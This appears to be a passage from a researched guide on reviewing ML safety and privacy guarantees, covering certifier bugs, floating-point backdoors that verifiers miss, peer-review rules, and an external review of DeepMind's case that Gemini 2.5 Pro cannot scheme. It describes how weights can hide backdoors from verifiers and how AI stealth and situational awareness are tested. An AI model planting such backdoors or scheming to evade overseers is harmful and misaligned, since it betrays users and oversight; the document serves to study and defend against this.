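Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. This remains a good reason not to rely on a fixed package of attacks. In Lee and Kim's tests, DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack, a popular package, but only 46.84% under PGD using the same type of gradient.

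The argument is much weaker against AI agents, which can read a paper, guess where the defence is vulnerable, write an attack and revise it when it fails. Agents in 2026 can already write machine-checked proofs about software and audit their own privacy code, so they can probably design an attack on an image classifier. Some of the calculation is already routine. *DiffBreak* includes a toolkit for attacking purifiers, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides another way to calculate exact gradients with limited memory.

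If an agent breaks the defence, anyone can verify the result by running the classifier on the altered images and measuring the changes. A failure shows only that one more attack did not work. To judge how much that failure means, the reviewer can first ask the same agent to break a defence with a known flaw. The flaw should be new, since the agent may have been trained on descriptions of the attacks on k-winners-take-all and DiffPure.

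## Compare the theorem with the code and hardware that run

A robustness proof usually describes a network that calculates with exact numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. The program that issues the certificates can also have ordinary bugs. A reviewer therefore has to check that the proof applies to the program and the model that the authors release.

### How a Lipschitz bound certifies a label

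A classifier gives every label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Suppose the top score is 5 and another label scores 3, which is a margin of 2. A Lipschitz bound L limits how much the margin can change for each unit of distance that the input moves. If L is 4, moving the input by 0.3 can reduce the margin by at most 1.2, so the top label stays ahead. A certifier can guarantee the label within a distance ε if

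top score − score of label j > Lⱼ · ε for every other label j

To find L, the certifier calculates each layer's operator norm, which is the most the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and multiplies these norms together. For the last layer, it uses the difference between the two labels' weights. It does these calculations once per network, and each certificate then takes only a few comparisons. The certifier misses some robust images if L is too large and issues false certificates if L is too small.

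Leino, Wang and Fredrikson built a certifier on this idea in 2021, along with a way to train "globally robust" networks that suit it.

### Three flaws in one certifier

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) reports two bugs and a rounding problem in the certifier's public code.

The most serious bug is in the calculation of L. The code repeatedly multiplies a vector by a layer's weights and scales the result back to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, it divides by the vector's length plus 0.000000001. This constant makes almost no difference for ordinary weights, but if the weights are very small, it can be larger than the vector's length. The scaled vector is then too short, which makes the estimate of L too low.

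To demonstrate the bug, Tobler and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last. These steps cancel out, so the true L barely changed, but the certifier's estimate of it became tiny. The certifier then certified 98.42% of the 10,000 test images as both correctly classified and robust at a distance of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

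Someone could use this trick to post a model online and advertise it as robust. A sceptical reader might still have questioned the result, because the best comparable figure Tobler and colleagues cite is 95.7%, at a distance of only 0.3.

The second bug is in how the code handles ties. The code should compare the top label's score with the score of every other label, but it skips any score equal to the top one. If all the scores are equal, nothing remains to compare, and the code certifies the label at any distance. A tie is the least robust output possible, since the smallest change can break it. An attacker who can read the weights can search for an input that produces a tie, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on three datasets.

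The rounding problem affects networks with weights of about 10⁻³⁸, near the bottom of the usual number format's range. The computed L rounds to 0, so the code again certifies everything.

Even without these flaws, the code would not be sound, meaning some of its certificates could be false. It computes the operator norm with a method that approaches it from below, so L is too small if the method stops early.

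### The verified replacement

Tobler and colleagues wrote a new certifier in Dafny and proved that it meets a specification. In words, the specification is that if the network gives input v a set of scores, L contains valid bounds for the network, and the program certifies those scores at distance ε, then every input within ε of v gets the same label as v. They also proved that the part of the program that calculates L produces valid bounds. The proofs assume some standard facts about vectors and matrices.

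The new program approaches the operator norm from above, so stopping early still gives a valid upper bound. It also uses exact fractions, which avoids rounding but is slow. Calculating L took 17 minutes for an MNIST network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 one, though each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

The old and new certifiers give almost the same results on normally trained networks. At a distance of 0.3, the old one certified 95.76% of MNIST test images and the new one certified 95.74%. For CIFAR-10, at a distance of 0.141, the figures were 46.42% and 46.12%. The bugs therefore probably had little effect on results for such networks. They matter most when someone else supplies the weights or the inputs.

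The new certifier handles only fairly simple networks, without convolutions or bias terms (constants added in each layer). Tobler and colleagues also point out that the specification describes a network that calculates with exact numbers, while the network people run uses rounded ones.

### A sum that depends on its order

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. The 32-bit version can store every whole number up to 16,777,216, but the next number it can store is 16,777,218. The order of a sum can therefore change the answer:

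(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line, the computer rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, so the 1 disappears. With 64-bit numbers, both lines give 1, and the same problem appears only at around 9 quadrillion.

Each layer of a neural network adds up many products. The order of addition affects rounding and depends on the chip, the software library and how many inputs the computer processes at once, so the same weights can give slightly different scores on different machines. Rounding can also break a property that a proof relies on. SoftSign, a function used in some networks, always increases in exact arithmetic, but Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that the 32-bit version decreases slightly between 15 and 15.000003.

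Such small errors can defeat a verifier. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, which is supposed to determine exactly whether an adversarial example exists. They darkened test images until the verifier only just certified them. They then took the altered image that came closest to changing the label and made tiny random changes to it until rounding errors changed the label.

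Jia and Rinard tried 64 images on each of five programs for running the network and succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. One program, which used a faster method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, did not certify any of the darkened MNIST images. But when Jia and Rinard were allowed to choose the network's weights, they could make CROWN certify a false claim too.

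### Right about the ideal network, wrong about the deployed one

Some later verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, ICML 2025) proves that this is not enough, because a verifier can compute correct bounds on the scores of the ideal network, which uses exact arithmetic, while the deployed network produces scores outside them.

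In their threat model, the attacker writes the network's weights and knows what hardware and software will run it. The attacker adds a neuron that computes a sum like the one above, whose result depends on the precision or order of the additions and not on the input image. One result leaves the network's labels unchanged, and the other makes it give wrong labels.

One network built this way had 98.11% accuracy on MNIST with 64-bit numbers and 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier set-ups on their networks, and all ten missed the backdoors that depend on precision. MIPVerify, for instance, still certified 97 of the 100 images they tried.

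The ten set-ups had mixed success in detecting backdoors that depend on order. All ten detected the easiest one, which depended on batch size. On the same graphics processor and with the same library, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten. Six of the ten set-ups missed a harder backdoor, which was active in only one of the eight environments tested. All ten missed the hardest, but it was not active in any of the eight environments.

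Szász and colleagues say that their aim was theoretical and that their backdoors are easy to spot because they need very large weights. They suggest that an attacker could hide these weights by spreading them over several layers. The threat is realistic for anyone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a verifier to decide whether it is safe, but it matters much less to a team that trained its own network.

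### How much rounding matters without tampering

Toby Murray, one of the three people behind the Dafny certifier, later exploited the gap in its specification. His paper *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) reports false certificates for all three original networks, but only at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search of the certified test images found none at the distances people normally use. The search could have missed some, but the rounding errors in these networks are very small compared with the margins.

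Murray then tampered with the networks. For MNIST, this meant adding 1,000,000 to every value in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so the addition rounds away most of the detail in the original values. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier did not detect the change, because bias terms do not affect L. This time the search found false certificates at the normal distances.

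Murray's new certifier makes an allowance for rounding. It issues a certificate only if

margin − L · ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

where E₁ is the largest possible rounding error in the margin at the original input, and E₂ is the largest at any input within ε. It refused to certify any of the known counterexamples. The table shows what this costs on the untampered networks and how many false certificates the older certifier issued after the tampering.

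| Network | Distance | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | False certificates found after tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 24 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 370 |

The allowance for rounding error reduces the certified share only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. There, measuring the actual error with a 64-bit copy of the network raised the share to 32.95%.

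The case for ignoring rounding is weaker at lower precision. When the networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates at distances up to about 0.009, which is no longer negligible next to 0.141. The new certifier could not certify anything at that precision. Many deployed models use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so authors who verify a 32-bit model should not assume that the result holds for a lower-precision version.

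Murray's theorems have machine-checked proofs, but these don't cover the certifier, a separate Python program of about 2,000 lines that nobody has verified.

Another approach is to verify the network's code directly. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools answered correctly for 11% of them and incorrectly for 3%, so about one in five of their verdicts was wrong. The researchers found that the tools are improving, but for now a reviewer should not treat such a verdict as proof.

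### The low-order bits of private noise

Rounding can also break differential privacy. The usual proofs assume that random noise can take any value, so that every published answer is possible whatever the true answer is, but a computer can generate only certain values. The SampCert library's noise generators produce whole numbers for this reason.

As an exaggerated example, suppose a program's noise is always a multiple of 0.3. The published answer is then a multiple of 0.3 if the true count is 0, and 1 plus a multiple of 0.3 if the true count is 1. An answer of 0.6 is possible in the first case but not the second. Anyone who sees it can tell which of the two counts is true, so no finite ε holds, however much noise the program adds.

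In *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits for Differential Privacy* (2012), Ilya Mironov showed that ordinary Laplace noise generators leave similar but much smaller gaps. The leak is in the low-order bits of the published number, which people rarely look at. A privacy audit that only compares that number with a threshold would probably miss the leak, because the noise has almost exactly the right spread. A reviewer should ask which noise generator the code uses.

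### Certificates for the unlearned model that people receive

In unlearning, rounding errors can build up over a series of deletions. Suppose a service stores a total of 16,777,216 as a 32-bit floating-point number, and someone deletes a record worth 0.5. The computer rounds the new total, 16,777,215.5, back up to 16,777,216. After 1,000 such deletions, the stored total is unchanged, but it should be 500 lower. Checking the published total against the stored one would not reveal the error.

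Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Mathematical to Executable Certificates for Machine Unlearning*, found the same failure in a stress test using ridge regression, a simple model that developers can fit by solving a system of equations. The service updated its stored equations after every deletion, and a basic check confirmed that the new model solved them. Of 9,000 models produced from 32-bit equations, this check approved 1,703 that differed from the retrained model by more than the 0.1% tolerance.

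Zhao and colleagues' own method also tracks how much the stored equations could differ from the correct ones. It approved none of the bad models, but at the first attempt it failed to approve about a third of the good ones. When the service stored its equations as 64-bit numbers, all 9,000 models were within the tolerance and the method approved every one. Using more precise numbers may therefore be the easiest fix.

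They also applied their checks to four published unlearning methods, without changing how those methods update the model:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Newton removal, by Guo and colleagues | In three runs, the check called for full retraining 0, 2 and 4 deletions earlier than the original code did |
| Newton direct perturbation | With 32-bit numbers, checking the final model directly gave an error bound typically 2.28 times tighter than adding up separate bounds |
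| ScaleGUN, for graph data | All 15 certificates tested remained valid |
| CEU, for deleting links from a graph | The typical difference from retraining was 8.9%, far above the 0.1% tolerance |

None of these results refutes a published guarantee. For Newton removal, rounding left too little room for the stricter check to confirm the certificate for the last few deletions. A more direct comparison with retraining suggested that the original code was already cautious. For CEU, Zhao and colleagues chose the 0.1% tolerance themselves, and the method's own guarantee is a different, randomised one.

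A certificate of this sort covers one particular file, so any later change to its numbers, including compressing the model, requires a new check. BF16 and FP16 are two common formats that use 16 bits per number, but BF16 keeps fewer significant digits. In one test, no BF16 file could meet the 0.1% tolerance, while an FP16 file of the same size could.

The stress test and the main deletion service cover only a simple final layer on top of a fixed network. Being close to the retrained model also does not prove that the deleted data is gone, as Guo and colleagues showed with their example of a leftover weight. To get a privacy guarantee, the developer still has to add an amount of random noise based on the certified distance.

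### What authors should supply

- Code that matches the algorithm as written, with a comment wherever it differs. The comments should cover constants added to avoid dividing by zero, the handling of ties, and any averaging over a batch, which caused the fault in backpropagation clipping. For a Lipschitz certifier like the ones above, authors can also halve one layer's weights, double the next layer's, and confirm that the certificates stay the same.
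- The precision, hardware, library versions and batch size for which the guarantee holds. Manino and colleagues note that ONNX, a common file format for sharing networks, leaves out much of this information. If the order of additions is fixed, a verifier that uses the same order, precision and rounding can be sound for the deployed network. *TAO* (2025) mentions a tool that can work out the order a system uses. If the order varies, the proof needs an allowance for rounding that covers every possible order.
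- A check on the released file itself, made after the last conversion or compression. Authors should publish the file's cryptographic hash with the result, so that users can confirm they have the same file. For differential privacy, a check of the finished model is not enough, because the guarantee concerns the random process that produced it. Those authors should also supply the noise generator and the exact settings of the final training run.

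## Rules for conferences and journals

Most of these checks take minutes or hours, but a leading conference can accept a paper even if nobody has done them. Conference rules leave most of the checking to the reviewer's judgement and offer few ways to correct a paper afterwards.

### What reviewers have to read

ICML (2026) gave reviewers four weeks for all their assigned papers. On its review form, reviewers assess whether proofs are correct and rest on reasonable assumptions. However, they need to read only the body of a paper, not the appendices, where authors usually put long proofs. NeurIPS (2026) has a similar rule for supplementary material, and in its template it tells authors to treat the appendix as "optional reading".

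NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist. They must say whether each theoretical result comes with "the full set of assumptions and a complete (and correct) proof", whether the abstract matches the results, and whether the paper discusses its limitations, including how its assumptions might fail in practice. These are good questions, but authors answer them about their own work. Answering "no" is generally not grounds for rejection, so authors have less reason to hide a weakness.

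NeurIPS expects reviewers of theory papers to examine the core arguments until they are highly confident in the results, but not to verify every line. Reviewers also judge assumptions by the norms of the existing literature. This does little to catch an unrealistic assumption that a whole subfield shares, such as the smoothness assumed in much of the work on certified unlearning. The guidelines do not require experiments in a theory paper. That is fair for an abstract result, but a reviewer can still ask for a test if the paper claims that a program protects people's data.

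Both conferences ask reviewers to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. A 3 means "fairly confident", and its description includes "Math/other details were not carefully checked." A paper could therefore be accepted even if every reviewer reported not checking the mathematics carefully. When a paper's main contribution is a guarantee, the area chair, who oversees its reviews, should look for this and ask one person to check the central proof.

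It is hard to measure how often reviewers skip a proof. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, blame short deadlines, weak incentives and a shortage of qualified reviewers. They cite a count of more than 27,000 NeurIPS submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. They also say, from their own experience, that finding and demonstrating a deep flaw takes much longer than several weeks. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal.

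The evidence is firmer that reviewers miss simpler problems, such as hallucinated references, which take far less time to check than a proof. Jessica Hullman, in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, cites an analysis that found one or more hallucinated references in at least 53 accepted NeurIPS 2025 papers.

### Code and AI tools

NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not allow reviewers to reject a paper just because it has none, unless code is central to the contribution. A reviewer could reasonably argue that code is central when the guarantee concerns a particular program. Authors cannot normally post links in their responses, but they can send the area chair an anonymous link if a reviewer asks for code. ICML does not publish supplementary material with the final paper, so authors are responsible for archiving any code they want to cite.

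USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has a separate committee that examines code and data and awards badges, including one for papers whose main results it reproduces. This is useful, but it would not necessarily catch a privacy bug, because a program that adds too little noise will still reproduce its published accuracy.

Rules on reviewers' use of AI vary. In 2026, ICML assigned each reviewer one of two policies. The stricter one banned language models. The other allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper, find related work and polish the review, but not to identify weaknesses or suggest questions for the authors. This appears to rule out using a model to search a submission for errors. A reviewer under the second policy could probably still ask a model a general question, such as how far apart two vectors of a given length can be.

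*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because reviewers connected with those papers had broken the policy on LLM use in reviewing that they had agreed to. NeurIPS planned an experiment that randomly assigns papers to review without AI, with an AI assistant, or with an assistant and structured guidance. ICLR's 2026 policy requires people to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for the result.

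Conferences have good reasons to keep submissions confidential and leave decisions to people, but the strictest rules on AI use in review also prevent a useful check. *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) describes a model that found a known error in a published proof from a single prompt, though it might have seen the correction during training. Conferences could avoid the confidentiality problem by asking authors to check their own papers this way and submit the report with the paper.

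### Correcting a paper after acceptance

NeurIPS lets authors make minor changes to their papers for a short time after the conference. It can also revoke a paper's publication status for ethical violations, which do not include honest mistakes in proofs.

ICML papers appear in the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR). According to PMLR's *Frequently Asked Questions*, anyone can propose a fix for an obvious typo in a paper's listing, but changing the paper itself requires the volume editor's permission. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they say that the largest conferences have no way to attach corrections. Correcting a paper against its authors' wishes is harder, since the PMLR page describes no way for a critic to attach a notice. ICLR allows public comments on submissions, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that few people see them and that they carry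 little weight.

The ACL Anthology, which hosts papers on language processing, shows that conference papers can have a proper correction system. Its page *Requesting Corrections* lists three options. An erratum is a short note to read alongside the original, a revision replaces the paper with a new version, and a retraction is for serious errors that can't be fixed.

Without a system for corrections, even small mistakes in a published paper may be hard to fix. *IEEE's refusal to issue corrections* (Haroz, 2020) describes an attempt to correct two small statistical mistakes in a workshop paper about the validity of research. IEEE, the publisher, replied that conference proceedings are a "snapshot" and suggested publishing a corrected paper elsewhere. Haroz points out that other venues would probably reject a paper with so little new material. IEEE also publishes the proceedings of the IEEE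 Symposium on Security and Privacy, but one episode at a small workshop several years ago is weak evidence about how that conference handles corrections today.

### The proposed refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS create a track for papers that refute or criticise earlier work. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, constructive and important, and the criticised authors would have a formal chance to respond. The conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. The proposal appeared in the position paper track at NeurIPS 2025.

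Schaeffer and colleagues mainly argue that errors spread when there is no recognised place to correct them. One of their examples is *Privacy for Free*. Another is a widely used OpenAI paper from 2020, which gave a formula for how much a language model's behaviour changes when it generates several answers and keeps the best one. The paper presented the formula as exact, and later studies relied on it, but it turned out to be only an upper bound. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no re-examination of those studies.

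Critiques can already appear in the main tracks, and several of the refutations in earlier sections did. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that reviewers are often indifferent to criticism of a paper they don't care about, and occasionally have ties to that paper. Their evidence is partly anecdotal, and they took part in several of the disputes they cite, so they are not neutral. They do have a useful precedent in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track, which organisers created partly because the main track gave researchers too little incentive to do that work.

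A refutations track could also encourage hostility or gaming, such as trivial criticisms of famous papers or an organised campaign against a rival. Schaeffer and colleagues would reject minor complaints and personal attacks, and they think giving the criticised authors a right of reply would help. They also accept that refutations can be wrong. In one case, researchers who had reported breaking a robustness defence later found errors in their experiments and revised their claims.

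The proposal for a new critique track doesn't answer the objection that it would take too much work. Experts would need to read both the original paper and the critique, and possibly several rounds of replies, yet the track's proponents say that conferences have too few qualified reviewers. The track would also favour critiques of influential papers, though a little-known privacy method can still do harm if a hospital uses it. A correction system like the ACL Anthology's would take less work for errors that everyone accepts, leaving the track for real disputes.

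As of December 2026, no major machine learning conference appears to have adopted the proposal. The closest thing is "Negative Results", one of the NeurIPS contribution types for 2026. Papers of this type must be surprising and change how people think about an important question. A refutation of an award-winning paper might qualify, but a corrected sensitivity bound for an obscure algorithm probably would not.

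### Similar errors in statistics journals

Journals usually allow more time for review than conferences, but they also publish faulty proofs. In *A Case for a "Refutations and Critiques" Track in Statistics Journals*, Li (2025) examines two papers from the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*.

The first, published in 2023, is about summarising large datasets with a few hidden factors. One proof assumes that two vectors become very long and concludes that their inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries, also becomes large. But the vectors (100, 0) and (0, 100) are both long, and their inner product is 0. Trying the step on two specific vectors, one of the quick checks for proofs, would have exposed the error.

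The same paper shows that certain quantities are each likely to stay within a limit, but the proof requires all of them to stay within it at once. If 1,000 independent quantities each have a 99% chance of staying within the limit, the chance that all of them do is about 0.004%. Li thinks this gap could probably be fixed.

The second paper, from 2025, uses neural networks to estimate an unknown function. Its proof has to show that the estimate is close to the true function. According to Li, the proof replaces a term for a network close to the estimate with a term for the best network available between two lines, and therefore skips the step it was supposed to establish. Another formula in the paper equates two quantities with different dimensions, an error that checking the units would catch.

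Li is an independent researcher, and the critique includes no reply from the researchers whose two papers it criticizes. The two-vector example is easy to confirm, but it refutes only the argument, not the result, which Li considers reasonable. Li also says that a diligent reviewer could have found some of the errors without reading all the supplementary material, so extra time may not help much unless someone is assigned to check the proof.

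### What cryptography learned

Cryptographers addressed part of this problem by agreeing on what security means, often defining it as a game. In one standard version, an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one of them, and wins by identifying which one was encrypted noticeably more often than guessing would. A proof typically shows that anyone who wins the game could solve a problem that people believe is hard, such as factoring large numbers.

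Clear definitions did not prevent wrong proofs. In 1994, Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages for encryption. It was in wide use when Victor Shoup found a gap in its security proof in 2001. Other researchers soon gave a different proof for the version that uses RSA, so the practical damage was limited.

The outcome was worse for OCB2, a method for encrypting messages and detecting tampering. Rogaway published it with a security proof in 2004, and it became an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu showed that an attacker who sees the encryption of one suitable two-block message can forge another ciphertext that the receiver will always accept. The forgery takes only a few simple operations on the blocks. Further work also showed how to recover secret messages.

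OCB2's security proof relied on a component that is safe only if the system never uses the same secret mask in two different ways. OCB2 broke this rule when the original message and the forged one had different lengths. The definition of security, the proof and the algorithm were all public, but for 14 years nobody noticed that the algorithm did not meet one of the proof's conditions. The attack does not affect the earlier version, OCB1, or the later one, OCB3.

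In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, which began circulating in 2004, Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes argued that the word "proof" encourages overconfidence, because proofs contain errors, definitions miss real attacks and the resulting bounds can be too weak to matter. For example, suppose a proof shows that breaking a cryptographic scheme takes at least 1/2⁶⁰ as much work as factoring a certain number, and factoring it takes 2⁸⁰ steps. The proof then rules out only attacks of fewer than 2²⁰ steps, about a million, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

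Oded Goldreich, a prominent theorist, replied that Koblitz and Menezes's article had basic philosophical flaws and misunderstood theoretical research in cryptography. Goldreich was right to defend the theory, since the claims about OAEP and OCB2 were exact enough for people to identify the faults. But Koblitz and Menezes were right that users often take a proof to mean more than it does, as later happened with OCB2.

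Machine learning can adopt cryptography's security games fairly easily. Membership inference already works like one, and a paper on unlearning could define a game that specifies what the attacker sees before and after each deletion. The long scrutiny that cryptographic standards receive is harder to copy, because researchers propose new defences every month and most of these will never attract a skilled attacker. OCB2's flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, so two years without an attack is weak evidence that a privacy theorem is correct.

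### An official guide to privacy claims

For differential privacy, reviewers can also use NIST's 2025 guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, which arrange the parts of a privacy claim in a pyramid. The top level contains ε and the unit of privacy, which specifies whose data or how much of it the guarantee hides. Lower levels include how an organisation collects the data and things that can undermine the guarantee, such as poor security.

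Papers often leave the unit of privacy unclear. In the worst case, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each message becomes ε = 20 for a person who wrote 20 messages, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of about 485 million. A reviewer can check this in a few minutes by asking how many records one person can contribute.

The NIST guidelines explain how to evaluate a claim, but they don't certify products or algorithms. A paper that says it "follows NIST guidance" still has to supply its proof, code and tests.

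### A review form

The times below are rough estimates for a reviewer who knows the field. They don't include the authors' own work.

| Check | Reviewer's time | What the authors supply | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone refute the claim? | 15 minutes | One sentence stating the data, the attacker and the allowed failure rate | Reword. Reject if no clear claim remains |
| Do the assumptions contain the conclusion? | 45 minutes | A numbered list, with evidence that each one holds for the real system | Reword if the theorem covers only a simple system. Reject if an assumption does all the work |
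| What can the attacker see and choose? | 15 minutes | A timeline of training, releases and requests | Reword to exclude adaptive attackers, or revise the proof |
| Is the bound strong enough to matter? | 10 minutes | The final number, with every constant and the unit of privacy | Reword. Reject if the bound was the main contribution |
| Is the proof correct? | 1 hour | The key step in the main text, ideally with a machine-checked proof | Revise if it can be repaired. Reject if the main theorem is false |
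| Could the test have failed? | 30 minutes | A privacy audit that catches a broken version, or an attack built for the defence | Revise if the test is weak. Reject if a good test refutes the main claim |
| Does the theorem describe the program? | 45 minutes | Code, precision, hardware and a list of differences from the algorithm | Revise and rerun the experiments |

The whole form takes about three hours and 40 minutes. A reviewer with less time can do the checks on the claim, the attacker and the bound in 40 minutes, and should tell the area chair that nobody has checked the proof. At NeurIPS, authors cannot upload a new version during review, so a paper that needs a new proof usually has to be rejected and resubmitted. Rewording can wait for the final version if it does not substantially change the abstract.

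Here is an invented abstract:

> WardTune provably protects patients when hospitals train language models on their medical notes. Under a mild smoothness assumption, it satisfies differential privacy with ε = 8 per note. In an audit with 200 planted notes, our attack did no better than chance.

The privacy guarantee in the abstract is for patients, but the one in the theorem is only for single notes. For a patient with ten notes, ε could be 80. Even for one note, ε = 8 is a very weak bound, so "provably protects" needs rewording. The reviewer should also ask why the proof requires smoothness when the proof for DP-SGD does not. With only 200 planted notes, the audit could not have refuted a claim of ε = 8. The authors should repeat it with ε set to 1 and show that it detects a version with too little noise. The paper needs revision, and the reviewer should reject it if the guarantee depends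 on an assumption that the hospital's model does not meet.

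## Review a safety case for an AI system

A safety case review helps a company decide whether to train or release a system, so an error can do more damage than one in a conference paper. A safety case also takes longer to review than the form for papers allows, because it combines many kinds of evidence and makes a claim about what will happen in the world.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Many safety cases use a format called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). A claim is a statement that can be true or false. Evidence is something people have observed or proved, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, supports a larger claim. A diagram of the case looks like a tree, with one claim at the top and evidence at the bottom.

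Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patients' notes. Part of its safety case might read:

- Claim: fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries give a wrong drug dose.
- Evidence: pharmacists checked 3,000 summaries and found no wrong doses.
- Argument: the summaries came from a random sample of the hospital's notes, the pharmacists would have noticed a wrong dose, and the hospital will use the same version of the model.

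The numbers fit the claim, because the pharmacists would have had only about a 5% chance of finding no wrong doses if 1 in 1,000 summaries had one.

The claim can easily become stronger as people repeat it. "We found no wrong doses" becomes "the model does not give wrong doses", which leaves out the error rate. "The model is incapable of giving wrong doses" then turns a result about frequency into a claim about ability. "Patients are safe from dosing errors" also depends on doctors, other software and future versions of the model. Each new version of the claim needs new evidence, even though it sounds like a summary of the previous one.

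### DeepMind's case that a model cannot scheme

*Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a 2025 safety case about scheming for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means pursuing hidden aims against the wishes of a model's developers. The safety case is an inability case, an argument that the model would lack the abilities to cause severe harm even if it had bad aims.

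The case focuses on two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is what a model knows about itself, its deployment and its oversight, and how well it can use that knowledge. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
- The model lacks top human-level stealth, or it lacks sufficient situational awareness.

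If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supports the first with published work on situational awareness and a comparison with human employees. It supports the second with the model's results on five tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. These tests use proxy tasks, simplified exercises that stand in for the real situation.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes an outside review of this argument, published in April. The team came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, the nonprofit SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four months of one person's time. They relied mainly on public documents.

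Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked the scope and logic, built its own model of the system and listed ways severe harm could arise. Finally, it weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case does not justify its conclusion. The reviewers' combined notes from the first reading already contained most of the main concerns.

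### An incomplete claim with undefined terms

The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that a model X, used in a deployment Y, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The text mostly discusses harm from scheming, and the abstract says "almost certainly incapable", but the diagram includes neither limit. It is also unclear whether "internal deployment" means use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

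DeepMind clarified the claim before the review began. As the reviewers understood it, the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The claim therefore depends on oversight that the case barely describes.

The case does not define "severe harm", "top human-level stealth" or "basic situational awareness" precisely. Another DeepMind paper describes severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves society to set the exact threshold. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, because without one nobody could refute the claim. They chose roughly $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

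The first premise relies on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, to which the reviewers offer counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put the cost to the UK at up to £2.3 billion. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code.

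These examples refute the claim as worded, but they are weaker against what DeepMind probably meant. Both were accidents, and Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. The reviewers' best example, which they mention only briefly, is the French bank Société Générale, which lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 because of a trader's deliberate, unauthorised deals. DeepMind could still reply that hiding the deals took unusual stealth.

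### Weak links between the tests and the claims

The reviewers judged how strongly the test results supported each claim by asking whether those results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They gave ratings in words because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The model does worse than humans on the stealth tasks | Moderate |
| The stealth tasks reflect the ability needed for real scheming | Moderate |
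| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| The model fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks sufficient situational awareness | Weak |

The tests support claims about how a model performs on these tasks better than claims about the ability behind them. Nine of the 11 awareness tests check, with little variation, whether the model notices that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model that understands its situation could also fail because it uses tools badly or gives up too early.

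They think only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. The tests also examine the model largely on its own, while a deployed system includes instructions, memory, tools and human reviewers. The team's diagram of such a system has 11 components, and the team says the tests cover only one.

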